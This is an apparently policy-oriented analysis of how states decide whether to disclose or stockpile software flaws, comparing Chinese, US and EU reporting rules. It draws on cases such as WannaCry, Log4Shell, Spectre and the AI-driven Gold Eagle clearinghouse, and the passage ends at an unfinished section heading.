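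A replacement flaw isn't always as good. An agency's access to one ministry's mail server may depend on a flaw in that server's software, and hundreds of flaws in other programs would not replace it.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The standard example of a flaw kept secret that harmed others is the one behind EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA built to attack Windows network file sharing. It let an attacker take over a computer without its user doing anything. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to *The Washington Post* in 2017. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a set of NSA tools and began publishing them. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue.

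On May 12 the WannaCry worm used the exploit to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances, petrol stations in China could not take electronic payments, and Russia's interior ministry lost the use of about a thousand computers. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June the NotPetya attack, which Western governments attribute to Russia, used the same exploit among other methods. Buchanan estimates that the damage probably exceeded $10 billion. American companies, including Merck and FedEx, suffered some of it.

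*Economics of vulnerability disclosure*, a 2018 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, classifies EternalBlue as a case of non-disclosure. The exploit was also stolen, so nobody needed to rediscover the flaw, and even a carefully measured rediscovery rate would have understated the danger. An agency estimating p has to add the chance that someone steals its tools, and a single theft exposes more when the stockpile is larger.

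Most of the victims of the WannaCry attack were outside the United States. The NSA could have estimated the losses at home correctly and still kept the flaw secret, because the formula leaves out losses abroad, such as those at English hospitals and Chinese petrol stations. An agreement between states could in principle make each take account of the other's losses.

Earlier disclosure would have helped, but it is hard to say how much. WannaCry came 59 days after the patch, and a great many machines still lacked it. Reporting the flaw years earlier would have given their owners more time to update or replace them, but old machines that nobody maintains would have stayed vulnerable anyway.

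### The case for helping

The best argument for helping is that a state repairs its own systems when it repairs shared ones. The other arguments are about harm that starts in the rival's country, which adds to L, the loss a state expects from leaving a flaw open.

A state that trades with its rival also suffers some of that harm. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who argue that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world much as the COVID pandemic did. American companies would run short of parts, whoever was behind the attack.

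For ordinary flaws, supply-chain losses change the calculation only slightly. If trade passes a tenth of a 100-point Chinese loss to the United States, Washington's L rises from 100 to 110, and keeping the flaw stops being worthwhile at p = 0.091 instead of 0.10. If half the loss reaches the United States, the threshold falls to 0.067. The supply-chain argument is therefore strongest for the few flaws that could stop whole industries, such as one in port or power-grid software, but those are also the flaws military planners most want.

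Criminals are a simpler common enemy. Neither government gains when a gang uses a flaw to extort a hospital, and WannaCry showed that a state's attack can disrupt its own neighbours and partners. MacCarthy and Schonander point to unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, and to a 2026 Brookings report on AI risks from non-state actors. But governments do not always treat criminals as enemies. Moore and colleagues raised the possibility that Russia tacitly supports cybercrime. In their model, such support could have the perverse effect of increasing patching, because it raises the general danger.

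Bagnall argues that it matters more for everyone to patch at the same time now that AI makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement. American spies would have lost little if openEuler had received the few days' notice it lacked in the Pixfold example, since the flaw was about to become public anyway.

### The case for refusing

An intelligence agency, however, can point to particular sources it would lose. Buchanan has long held that cyber operations are much more useful for slowly gathering information and shaping the environment than for causing blackouts. A government that learns of a rival's military plans this way gets something it may not be able to buy elsewhere. Its V could be far above 10, and the officials who know its value usually can't disclose it.

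Many machines never get a patch, and spies can still break into them through flaws that are already public. Helping a rival install patches would close these openings too, so an agency would lose more access than it may seem.

The possibility of war gives a state another reason to refuse. Access to a rival's power grid may have almost no value for years, then become very valuable in the first week of a conflict. American agencies say that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, has prepared such access inside American infrastructure. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, said on ChinaTalk that having Mythos could give Ukraine an advantage over a Russia that lacked it. Commanders in rival states would question helping the other side defend itself against a weapon they might need.

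A flaw kept for use in a war is useful only if it survives until the war starts. If the chance of someone finding it is 6% a year, it has a 73% chance of lasting five years. At 30% a year, the chance is 17%. A military that expects AI to keep improving would do better to work on finding new flaws quickly than on guarding old ones. It would then lose less by reporting the old ones, though this doesn't give it a reason to report them.

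Chinese officials may also want an AI comparable to Mythos before they trust any exchange of flaws. In a speech in 2026, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". He warned that without an equivalent, China would face "one-way transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws but China could not do the same to American ones. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* reports the speech along with 360's answer to Mythos, a system called Tulongfeng. The company says its AI has found more than 3,400 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities have validated over 100. Zhou was promoting a product, but the worry is reasonable. If Washington offered Beijing a list of flaws, Beijing could not tell whether the Americans had held back the ones they still wanted. A Chinese AI that searched the same code could at least check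 the list for gaps.

Exchanging lists would also let a rival estimate what a state's AI is good at finding and, less certainly, what it overlooks. Reinhold and colleagues count states' reluctance to reveal their capabilities among the main obstacles to reducing stockpiles.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason not to equip both sides equally. In their model, an AI company decides when a defender and an attacker get its new system. The attacker's job is shorter because the defender must complete the whole repair. Giving both sides the system at once does not help the defender and can leave it worse off, whereas giving it to the defender first reduces attacks.

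The model assumes that defender and attacker are different parties, but a rival state is both. If Chinese hospitals get an American tool early, Chinese intelligence may too. This is a strong objection to sharing the AI itself, and a fairly strong one to sharing flaws that have no patch. It is a much weaker objection to giving a few days' notice of a finished patch, because that gives the rival one flaw for a short time instead of a means of finding thousands.

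### Sharing nuclear safety with an enemy

States have helped their enemies with safety before. The best-known case is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, which would have endangered Americans too.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared several such cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that political will is not always enough, because complicated safety devices take practical know-how that engineers have to pass on through close contact and with some trust in one another. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that earlier contact between experts helped cooperation with the Soviet Union, while the lack of it held back cooperation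 with China and Pakistan, even where circumstances otherwise favoured sharing.

American officials also objected to helping Pakistan because they feared that better control over its weapons would encourage it to keep them closer to readiness, which could increase the overall danger. RAND compares this to people driving faster once they have seatbelts and brakes. A state that trusted its own networks more might also be more willing to start a cyber conflict. There is little evidence either way for software, and few people would leave a hospital's server unpatched for that reason.

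The comparison with nuclear locks fails because the two technologies protect different parties. A lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer from that warhead and took no weapon away from the United States, whereas a patch on a Chinese server can remove an American means of attack. Washington gave up much less in the nuclear case than it would by disclosing a flaw its spies were using.

Software is easier in other ways. A patch for shared code protects both countries, and neither has to teach the other's engineers how its own weapons work. The two sides need the trust between experts that Ding describes when they exchange unpatched flaws or send engineers to work together. That trust would have to develop through less sensitive dealings, such as regular contact between emergency response teams.

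## Where does a reported flaw go in the United States and in China?

A company in China that learns of a flaw in one of its products must tell the government within two days. An American company does not have to tell its government, although since July 2026 the US government has run a clearinghouse that invites such reports. Reporting through either route can give an intelligence service access to a flaw before it is patched.

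### What Chinese law requires

China's internet regulator, its police ministry (the Ministry of Public Security) and its industry ministry (the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology) issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021. The rules took effect that September. Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon tails*, a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, reprint the text. Most of the duties fall on the "provider" of a network product, a term that covers makers of both hardware and software. A flaw takes this route:

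1. The provider learns of the flaw, from its own tests or from someone else. It must check the flaw immediately and assess how much harm it could do. If the mistake is in a component from another maker, it must tell that maker.
2. Within two days the provider reports the flaw to the industry ministry's database, giving the product, the version, the technical details and the likely harm.
3. The ministry passes the report to CNCERT/CC and to the police ministry's cybersecurity notification centre.
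4. The provider repairs the flaw promptly and helps affected users to install the update.

The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists, unless the provider has agreed and the researchers have gone through the authorities. Researchers may not release code that exploits the flaw or exaggerate how dangerous it is.

China forbids anyone to give information about an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's provider. A Chinese researcher may therefore report an unpublished Windows flaw to Microsoft, but may not send the report to CERT/CC or a clearinghouse in Washington. A Chinese company could not join an American scheme for sorting unpatched flaws unless China changed this rule or authorised the exchange.

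The text is less clear about flaws that a Chinese company finds in other people's software. It imposes the two-day deadline on providers and only encourages other finders to report to the government. This distinction often doesn't matter for open-source code, because a company that ships a library inside its own product is the provider of that product.

If a Chinese company that sells a version of openEuler had found the Pixfold flaw on January 11, it could have told the two volunteers that day, and it would have had to tell the ministry by January 13, 19 days before the patch came out. If openEuler had instead received advance notice of the finished patch on January 25, the ministry would have heard by January 27, five days before the patch's release. Igor Seletskiy was therefore probably right about the two-day deadline when he objected to openEuler joining the linux-distros list.

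The industry ministry said the rules would make the handling of flaws more orderly and prevent serious security risks. Parts of the system fit that purpose. For example, the team behind the ministry's database for phone apps helps companies repair their software. China's Cybersecurity Law sets the penalties for providers that ignore their duties, and an amendment in force since January 1, 2026 raised the fines for serious breaches.

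### Who can read the reports

The industry ministry does not publish what its database receives. In *Sleight of hand*, also for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) used regulations, archived web pages, membership lists and procurement records to work out how the system operates. The database's five branches cover general network equipment, industrial control systems, Chinese-made products for government use, connected vehicles and phone apps. To log in, a user must be a Chinese national with a Chinese phone number, and the site is open only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Beijing time.

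Reports reach the intelligence services through CNCERT/CC, which keeps its own vulnerability database, the CNVD, and shares the contents with partner organisations that are supposed to build the information into security services. Cary and Del Rosso found that the listed partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that researchers have connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. The list shows that these bodies have access to reports, but not how quickly a given report reaches them or whether all reports do.

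The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws directly, through a separate database called the CNNVD. Companies join as "technical support units", of which there were 151 in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the quotas for all the members and calculated that, if every company meets its quota, the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. Of the 103 companies they could identify as members of the industry ministry's databases, 48 also supply the CNNVD.

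The same sharing could help defenders. A security company that hears of a flaw early can update its products to detect attacks before there is a patch. Cary and Del Rosso concede that this would give China a considerable advantage over the American system, but they could not confirm that security companies see all the reports.

### Log4Shell

The best-known test of the rules came within three months, in 2021, with a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. The flaw, later named Log4Shell, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record one specially written line. Typing the line into Minecraft's chat was enough. By one estimate, a tenth of digital systems were vulnerable.

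On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer on Alibaba Cloud's security team, emailed a report of the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software. By December 9 he had written again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on security forums. Later that month China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about threats, apparently because Alibaba had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly.

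Chen's email was lawful under the 2021 rules because Apache was the provider, but Alibaba had failed to tell Beijing as well. If it had met the two-day deadline, the ministry would have known about the flaw by November 26, nearly two weeks before it became public.

The legal basis for the suspension is uncertain. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry more likely relied on a clause in Alibaba's contract for the sharing platform than on the rules, though they thought the rules would have worked equally well. The penalty was mild for a company of Alibaba's size. But competitors could see that Alibaba had been penalized despite following what the rest of the world regards as good practice.

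National regulation sometimes reduced the supply of flaw reports, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than Scott and colleagues had expected. They examined which researchers various companies and open-source projects had credited with finding flaws, before and after the rules, to see whether Chinese researchers had stopped reporting to foreign makers, as many people expected. American policy had an effect too. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the same study found that reports from certain Chinese firms fell significantly after Washington put them on its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

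### Do the reports end up in attacks?

Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. The security company Recorded Future had better statistics, but they covered an earlier period and the intelligence ministry's own database, the CNNVD. In 2017 it found that the CNNVD was slow to publish the most serious flaws, in a pattern suggesting that the ministry's hackers could use them first. The ministry then deleted the historical data from the website.

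One flaw from before the rules can be traced from its finder to an attack. In November 2018 a Chinese researcher won a prize at a domestic hacking contest for breaking into an iPhone. China had already stopped its researchers from entering contests abroad, where software makers would have received their findings. MIT Technology Review later reported that attackers used the researcher's method to spy on Uyghurs before Apple released a patch in January 2019.

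Evidence about the industry ministry's database is less direct. CNCERT/CC's list of flaws in industrial control systems gained a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if the ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws it received, the manufacturers would have released patches and the flaws would have appeared on the list. A foreign manufacturer also told them that it reported its own flaws to the ministry but heard nothing about flaws others had found in its products, and that the number of reports it received from China had dropped sharply.

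That is one company's account, and the listing could have shrunk for other reasons, such as slow patches or researchers who stopped using a voluntary database. None of this evidence traces a flaw from the industry ministry's database to an attack. The main reasons to think this happens are who has access to that database and what the intelligence ministry did with its own before 2021.

### What Washington does with the flaws it holds

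American law lets the finder of a flaw choose whom to tell. But once a federal agency knows of a flaw that is new and not publicly known, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process applies. The White House published the process's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), six months after WannaCry. The charter favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

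A US agency sends the flaw to a secretariat with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA is the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. Other agencies then have five business days to say whether the flaw matters to them and whether they agree with the recommendation, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. An Equities Review Board settles disagreements by vote. Its members come from the Treasury, the departments of State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the White House budget office, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA, and no company has a seat. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision a year later.

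The exemptions are broad. An agreement with a foreign government or a company, or a sensitive operation, can restrict disclosure. In these cases the agency keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it only to the board's chair. An agency can also buy a tool without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI said it could not submit the method it had used to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone because it had not bought the technical details.

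The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, according to a government report, including ten first considered in earlier years. The report did not give the number withheld, so the total gives little indication of how often the government chooses disclosure. The process also rests on presidential authority, which was the main concern that Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, raised in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

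The charter says only that agencies will "appropriately safeguard" information about flaws that foreign governments have identified. That would oblige an American agency to keep a Chinese report from leaking, but not to pass the report to the software's maker or to leave the flaw unused in the meantime.

### Gold Eagle

President Trump ordered the new clearinghouse on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He directed the Treasury to set it up in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop participants from searching the same code twice, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which to repair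 first.

The White House (2026) announced the result, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. According to Cybersecurity Dive, anyone may submit a report through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University built for CERT/CC. Software analyses and ranks the reports, and CERT/CC then decides which to take up with the makers of the affected software. Engineers from industry and government help with the most urgent repairs. CISA has told people to keep using VINCE as usual for conventional reports, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

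It is harder to say who can see an unpatched flaw once it is inside the clearinghouse. At the launch, officials said they were still building a way to distribute flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Nor had the administration named the participating companies, though Anthropic has said it will join. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, takes part, and its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* says members can apply directly.

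In September CISA moved its own vulnerability reports from the university's platform to VINCE-NT, a successor that it manages itself. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, describes better tools for sorting reports and handling cases with many parties. A Chinese company would probably mind that a government agency now runs the system instead of a university, though an American company may not.

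The launch statement gave no figures for flaws repaired. A month later, the programme's value was still unclear, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, told the publication that industry was already doing the job and that the government should rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports before maintainers saw them. But she doubted that CERT/CC had the money for enough analysts, and said reports could wait weeks or months without them.

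Moussouris also objects to storing so many unpatched flaws together. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that attackers could get them all in one break-in instead of hacking a thousand organisations. Cary and Del Rosso gave the same reason in 2023 for not copying China's database. As a clearinghouse attracts more reports, it becomes a better target for Chinese intelligence, just as the industry ministry's database must be for the NSA.

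She also criticizes Gold Eagle for being able to coordinate only the people who join it. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expected a flowchart for each flaw, showing whom to tell and in what order. Two months after he said so, Chainguard released its PHP patch early. A Chinese laboratory that searches the same libraries will not appear on the flowchart.

The executive order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so it leaves open whether the NSA, which helped to plan the clearinghouse, may use a flaw reported there until the patch is out. CISA's model policy for reports about federal agencies' own systems limits the use of those reports to defensive purposes. Neither the order nor the White House statement sets that limit for Gold Eagle. The statement also quotes the Secretary of War on putting cyber defence on "a wartime footing", so Beijing has little reason to read it as an invitation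 to cooperate.

### The European rule

The European Union's reporting duty is narrower. Since September 11, 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report a flaw in their products once they have reliable evidence that attackers are using it. They report to a national response team and to ENISA at the same time. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay doing so on security grounds.

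The table shows how the three systems would apply to a company that ships Pixfold in a product, learns of the flaw on January 11, and discovers on January 20 that someone is exploiting it.

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw known, no attacks (January 11) | Report by January 13 | No general duty to report | No duty to report |
| Attacks discovered (January 20) | Government already knows | No general duty to report the flaw | Early warning by January 21, details by January 23 |
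| Patch released (February 1) | Provider helps users to update | No report due | Final report by February 15 |

In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists objected even to this duty. They warned that it would give European governments a running list of unpatched flaws, and asked for a ban on using the list for spying. The list is less tempting to spies than China's because attackers are already exploiting every flaw on it, so defenders are likely to notice those flaws soon. The duty also covers any company that sells in the EU, including Microsoft and Huawei, so European response teams will hear about exploited flaws from both American and Chinese makers.

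### What each side should assume

An American company that reports an unpatched flaw to a Chinese company should assume that the Chinese government will know about it within two days, and that the Ministry of State Security may be able to read the report before there is a patch. Even a trustworthy recipient may have no lawful way to prevent this. A Chinese engineer who reports a flaw to an American software maker faces less risk, because the maker doesn't have to tell the US government. But if the Chinese government sent the flaw to Gold Eagle, it would have to assume that the NSA could learn of it, and no published rule would stop the agency from using it.

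The sender can control how long that knowledge stays useful by telling the maker first and fixing a date for publication. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts a maker, whether or not there is a patch. The Chinese rules contain no such date, so a flaw that only the ministry knows about could stay secret indefinitely. In the earlier example, a secret flaw was worth 10 a year to a spy agency. At that rate, it would be worth about 0.5 over the 19 days between when the ministry heard of Pixfold and the patch, and about 0.1 over the five days that advance notice would allow. The true values are higher, since a spy who gets into a hospital's server in those five days can leave another way in that the patch will not remove.

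## Who is told when AI finds a serious flaw, and can China be told?

In most cases, American law lets a company tell a Chinese software maker about an unpatched flaw, and American companies have sometimes done so before telling their own government. Intel, for example, reportedly told Lenovo and Alibaba about processor flaws that US officials first learned about from the news in January 2018. In 2026, when AI models found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, the US government heard first. There is no public evidence that China learned of them before the press did.

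### China's request for Mythos

At a closed meeting in Singapore in spring 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was hosting unofficial talks, which often precede formal ones. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a *New York Times* story, reports that the White House National Security Council was alarmed by the request. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved it. Glasswing still had no Chinese member in July, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

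The refusal fits Anthropic's wider policy. Since September 2025 the company has barred majority Chinese-owned businesses from its services, wherever they operate, because Chinese law can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It had also caught Chinese state hackers using its coding tool against about 30 organisations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September 2026 essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He added that slowing AI down worldwide would require cooperation with China.

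These are good reasons to keep the model out of Chinese hands, but weaker reasons to keep quiet about what it finds.

The US government has at times been stricter than Anthropic about access. In the spring the administration was reportedly opposing the company's plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. On June 12 it sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic withdrew Fable from all public users. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

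The order therefore treated a bank in London much like one in Shanghai. Fable's return probably helped neither bank much, because it blocks sensitive cybersecurity queries and so is of limited use for finding flaws. MacCarthy and Schonander think access to American models might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they would keep the issue off the agenda of the official AI talks. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States.

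In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China even ordinary use of it. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. The foreign ministry has publicly responded by calling for rules made at the UN. Its spokesperson Mao Ning repeated the call in November after a British agency predicted that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026).

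### What exclusion costs Chinese defenders

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC made the most specific complaint, which ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated in April. They pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run many of the open-source programs and operating systems in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing members could learn of a flaw, write a fix and protect their systems. Chinese vendors would not be told about the flaw or advised on repairing it, so their systems would stay exposed for longer.

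The analysts overstate the loss for shared software. A Chinese vendor still gets the fix once it is public, so it misses only the head start, as openEuler did in the Pixfold example.

The loss is greater for software that only China uses. No Glasswing member has much reason to search a Chinese hospital's records system or a Chinese industrial controller, so neither will get an American patch. Chinese companies have to search that code themselves with whatever models they have. Just Security suggests that firms in China and Russia could instead buy more software and services from companies inside Glasswing, but Beijing has spent years trying to reduce its dependence on such companies.

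### What American export rules allow

The US Commerce Department controls exports of "cybersecurity items" under its Export Administration Regulations. The controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 countries, including Russia but not China, on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. When Commerce first proposed the controls in 2015, security researchers protested that they would need a licence to send a bug report abroad. The Wassenaar members rewrote the text in 2017, and the American version took effect in March 2022.

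The rule covers tools that generate, direct or deliver "intrusion software", meaning software that defeats a computer's protections in order to take data or run an attacker's instructions. It also covers the technical knowledge needed to develop such software. A detailed flaw report could easily contain that knowledge, so a note in the control list exempts vulnerability disclosure. The rule defines disclosure as identifying or reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to resolve it. A parallel exemption covers information needed to respond to an attack.

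That definition does not exclude China. An American laboratory may send a report to a Chinese maker whose product has the flaw, or to openEuler's engineers, who would prepare the update. The words "coordinating remediation" seem to fit CNCERT/CC as well. But the exemption depends on the purpose of the exchange, and CNCERT/CC shares reports with its partners, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security. A cautious company lawyer would want Commerce to confirm that a report to CNCERT/CC still qualifies.

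The regulations do not cover published material. Once anyone can download a program's source code or patch without restriction, no licence is needed, whoever downloads it, though some unusual encryption code requires a notice to the government first. This is why Huawei can build on the Linux kernel, and why the Sichuan hospital could install Pixfold's update without breaking any American rule. The exemption does not apply to an embargoed report, because its holders have agreed not to publish it yet.

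| What an American company sends | Recipient | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Public source code or a public patch | Anyone | No |
| Report of an unpatched flaw | Chinese maker or team that will repair it | No, under the disclosure exemption |
| The same report | Huawei | Possibly, see below |
| Controlled tool for delivering attacks, for use in testing | Private Chinese bank, insurer or medical institution | Usually no, unless the sender has reason to expect misuse |
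| The same tool | Chinese government body | Yes |

Huawei is a harder case because Commerce put it on the Entity List in 2019. Sending a listed company almost anything covered by the regulations requires a licence, including technical information that is not otherwise sensitive. Commerce recognised that this could harm security, and in August 2020 it gave Huawei a permanent but narrow authorisation for security research critical to keeping existing, fully operational networks and equipment reliable. The authorisation would probably cover a flaw in a Huawei router already running in a telephone network, but it might not cover an early warning about a library that Huawei plans to use in next year's product.

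This uncertainty leads organisations to exclude people whom the rules may not require them to exclude. The main international forum of incident response teams suspended Huawei in 2019 over the same restrictions. A similar worry about openEuler arose on the linux-distros mailing list in 2023, although the list's manager doubted that the sanctions applied.

Treasury sanctions are stricter, since they forbid Americans to do almost any business with the people and companies they name. In 2021 the Treasury sanctioned Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm, and Microsoft removed it from the early-warning programme described below. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. They could still download the kernel and read every patch, but people who find a flaw report it to the maintainer of that part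 of the code, so the sanctions affected the people who would do the repairs.

### Intel told Lenovo and Alibaba first

In June 2017 researchers at Google told Intel and other chip makers about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out in advance. The researchers showed that a malicious program could use the traces this leaves to read other programs' memory, so one customer on a cloud server might read another's passwords.

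The companies kept the flaws secret for seven months. They had planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but news leaked and they went public on January 3. Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told a small group of customers in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. The Department of Homeland Security said it had learned of the flaws from the news. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, told the newspaper it was nearly certain that Beijing knew of Intel's conversations with the Chinese companies. Alibaba said the suggestion that it had shared any information with the Chinese government was speculative and baseless.

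Intel told Congress that it had shared the information only with companies that could help protect users. The choice was sensible by that standard, because Lenovo had to prepare new firmware for millions of laptops and Alibaba had to separate the customers on its cloud servers, while Homeland Security had nothing to repair until the updates were ready. Intel added that it would have briefed the government before the planned disclosure date if the leak had not come first. Senators still complained at a hearing that July, because federal agencies ran the same processors and had been exposed for months.

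The case is the best precedent for giving Chinese companies advance notice. No one has publicly shown that the warning led to a Chinese attack, but such an attack might have gone undetected because reading memory in this way leaves few traces.

Chinese law has also changed since then. The two-day reporting rule would now cover Lenovo, which ships products containing the faulty chips. If Intel made the same decision today, it would have to assume it was briefing the Chinese government months before the repair.

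### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft has warned selected security firms about flaws before it releases patches, under its Active Protections Program. The firms' products can then protect customers who are slow to install updates. At least a dozen Chinese companies took part in 2025, according to ETH Zurich researcher Eugenio Benincasa, quoted by Bloomberg.

The attacks that led Microsoft to restrict them began that July, against SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organisation. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the underlying flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, told Reuters that Microsoft notified the programme's members on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7, a day before it released the patch. The patch was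 incomplete and attackers got round it, so Microsoft issued emergency fixes about two weeks later. By then the attackers had broken into hundreds of organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details. The timing makes a leak plausible but doesn't prove one. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves once the contest showed that SharePoint was open to attack, or obtained the details from someone outside the programme. In an earlier, proven case, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese member, in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code related to a Windows flaw turned up on a Chinese website.

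In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving some members sample attack code. They now get a written description at the same time as the patch. The company said the change applied to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, which would include China.

Microsoft seems to have read the Chinese rule more broadly than its text, since the two-day reporting duty does not apply to an antivirus firm that learns of a flaw in SharePoint. But Microsoft still had good reason to worry, because many Chinese security companies also contribute to the Ministry of State Security's database.

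The cut probably delays protection for Chinese customers by up to two weeks for each flaw, going by the gap between June 24 and July 8. It also removes the sample code that helps members write and test detection rules quickly. Members could still receive enough to protect people after the patch, when attacks usually multiply. In its compromise, Microsoft shortened advance notice almost to the time of public release because it could not tell which recipient, if any, had leaked.

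### A "backdoor" in Claude

Chinese reports of flaws in American products also meet distrust. By the end of August 2026, a Chinese vulnerability database had listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba had banned its staff from using the model. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao Qian, 2026) describes the episode as part of a pattern in which each government treats the other's technology as a threat. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The centre's Chinese translation of the essay identifies the database as the CNNVD, which the Ministry of State Security runs.

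The word "backdoor" matters because it means a way in that someone left on purpose. A company can fix a reported mistake and thank the finder, but if it patches a reported backdoor, it may seem to admit that the flaw was deliberate. The listing also came from a body tied to an intelligence service and concerned a product from the American AI company most openly hostile to Beijing, so an American reader would be inclined to dismiss it even if the technical finding was correct.

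A Chinese hospital that received an urgent patch from Washington would have doubts about it, since a fake patch is an effective way to break in. If the code were open source, Chinese engineers could read the patch and test it against the reported flaw. They could check much less if the product were American and closed-source, or if the warning left out the evidence. Xiao proposes a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, starting with named emergency contacts. A contact could confirm who sent a warning, but engineers would still have to check whether it was true.

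### A mathematical weakness that Anthropic published

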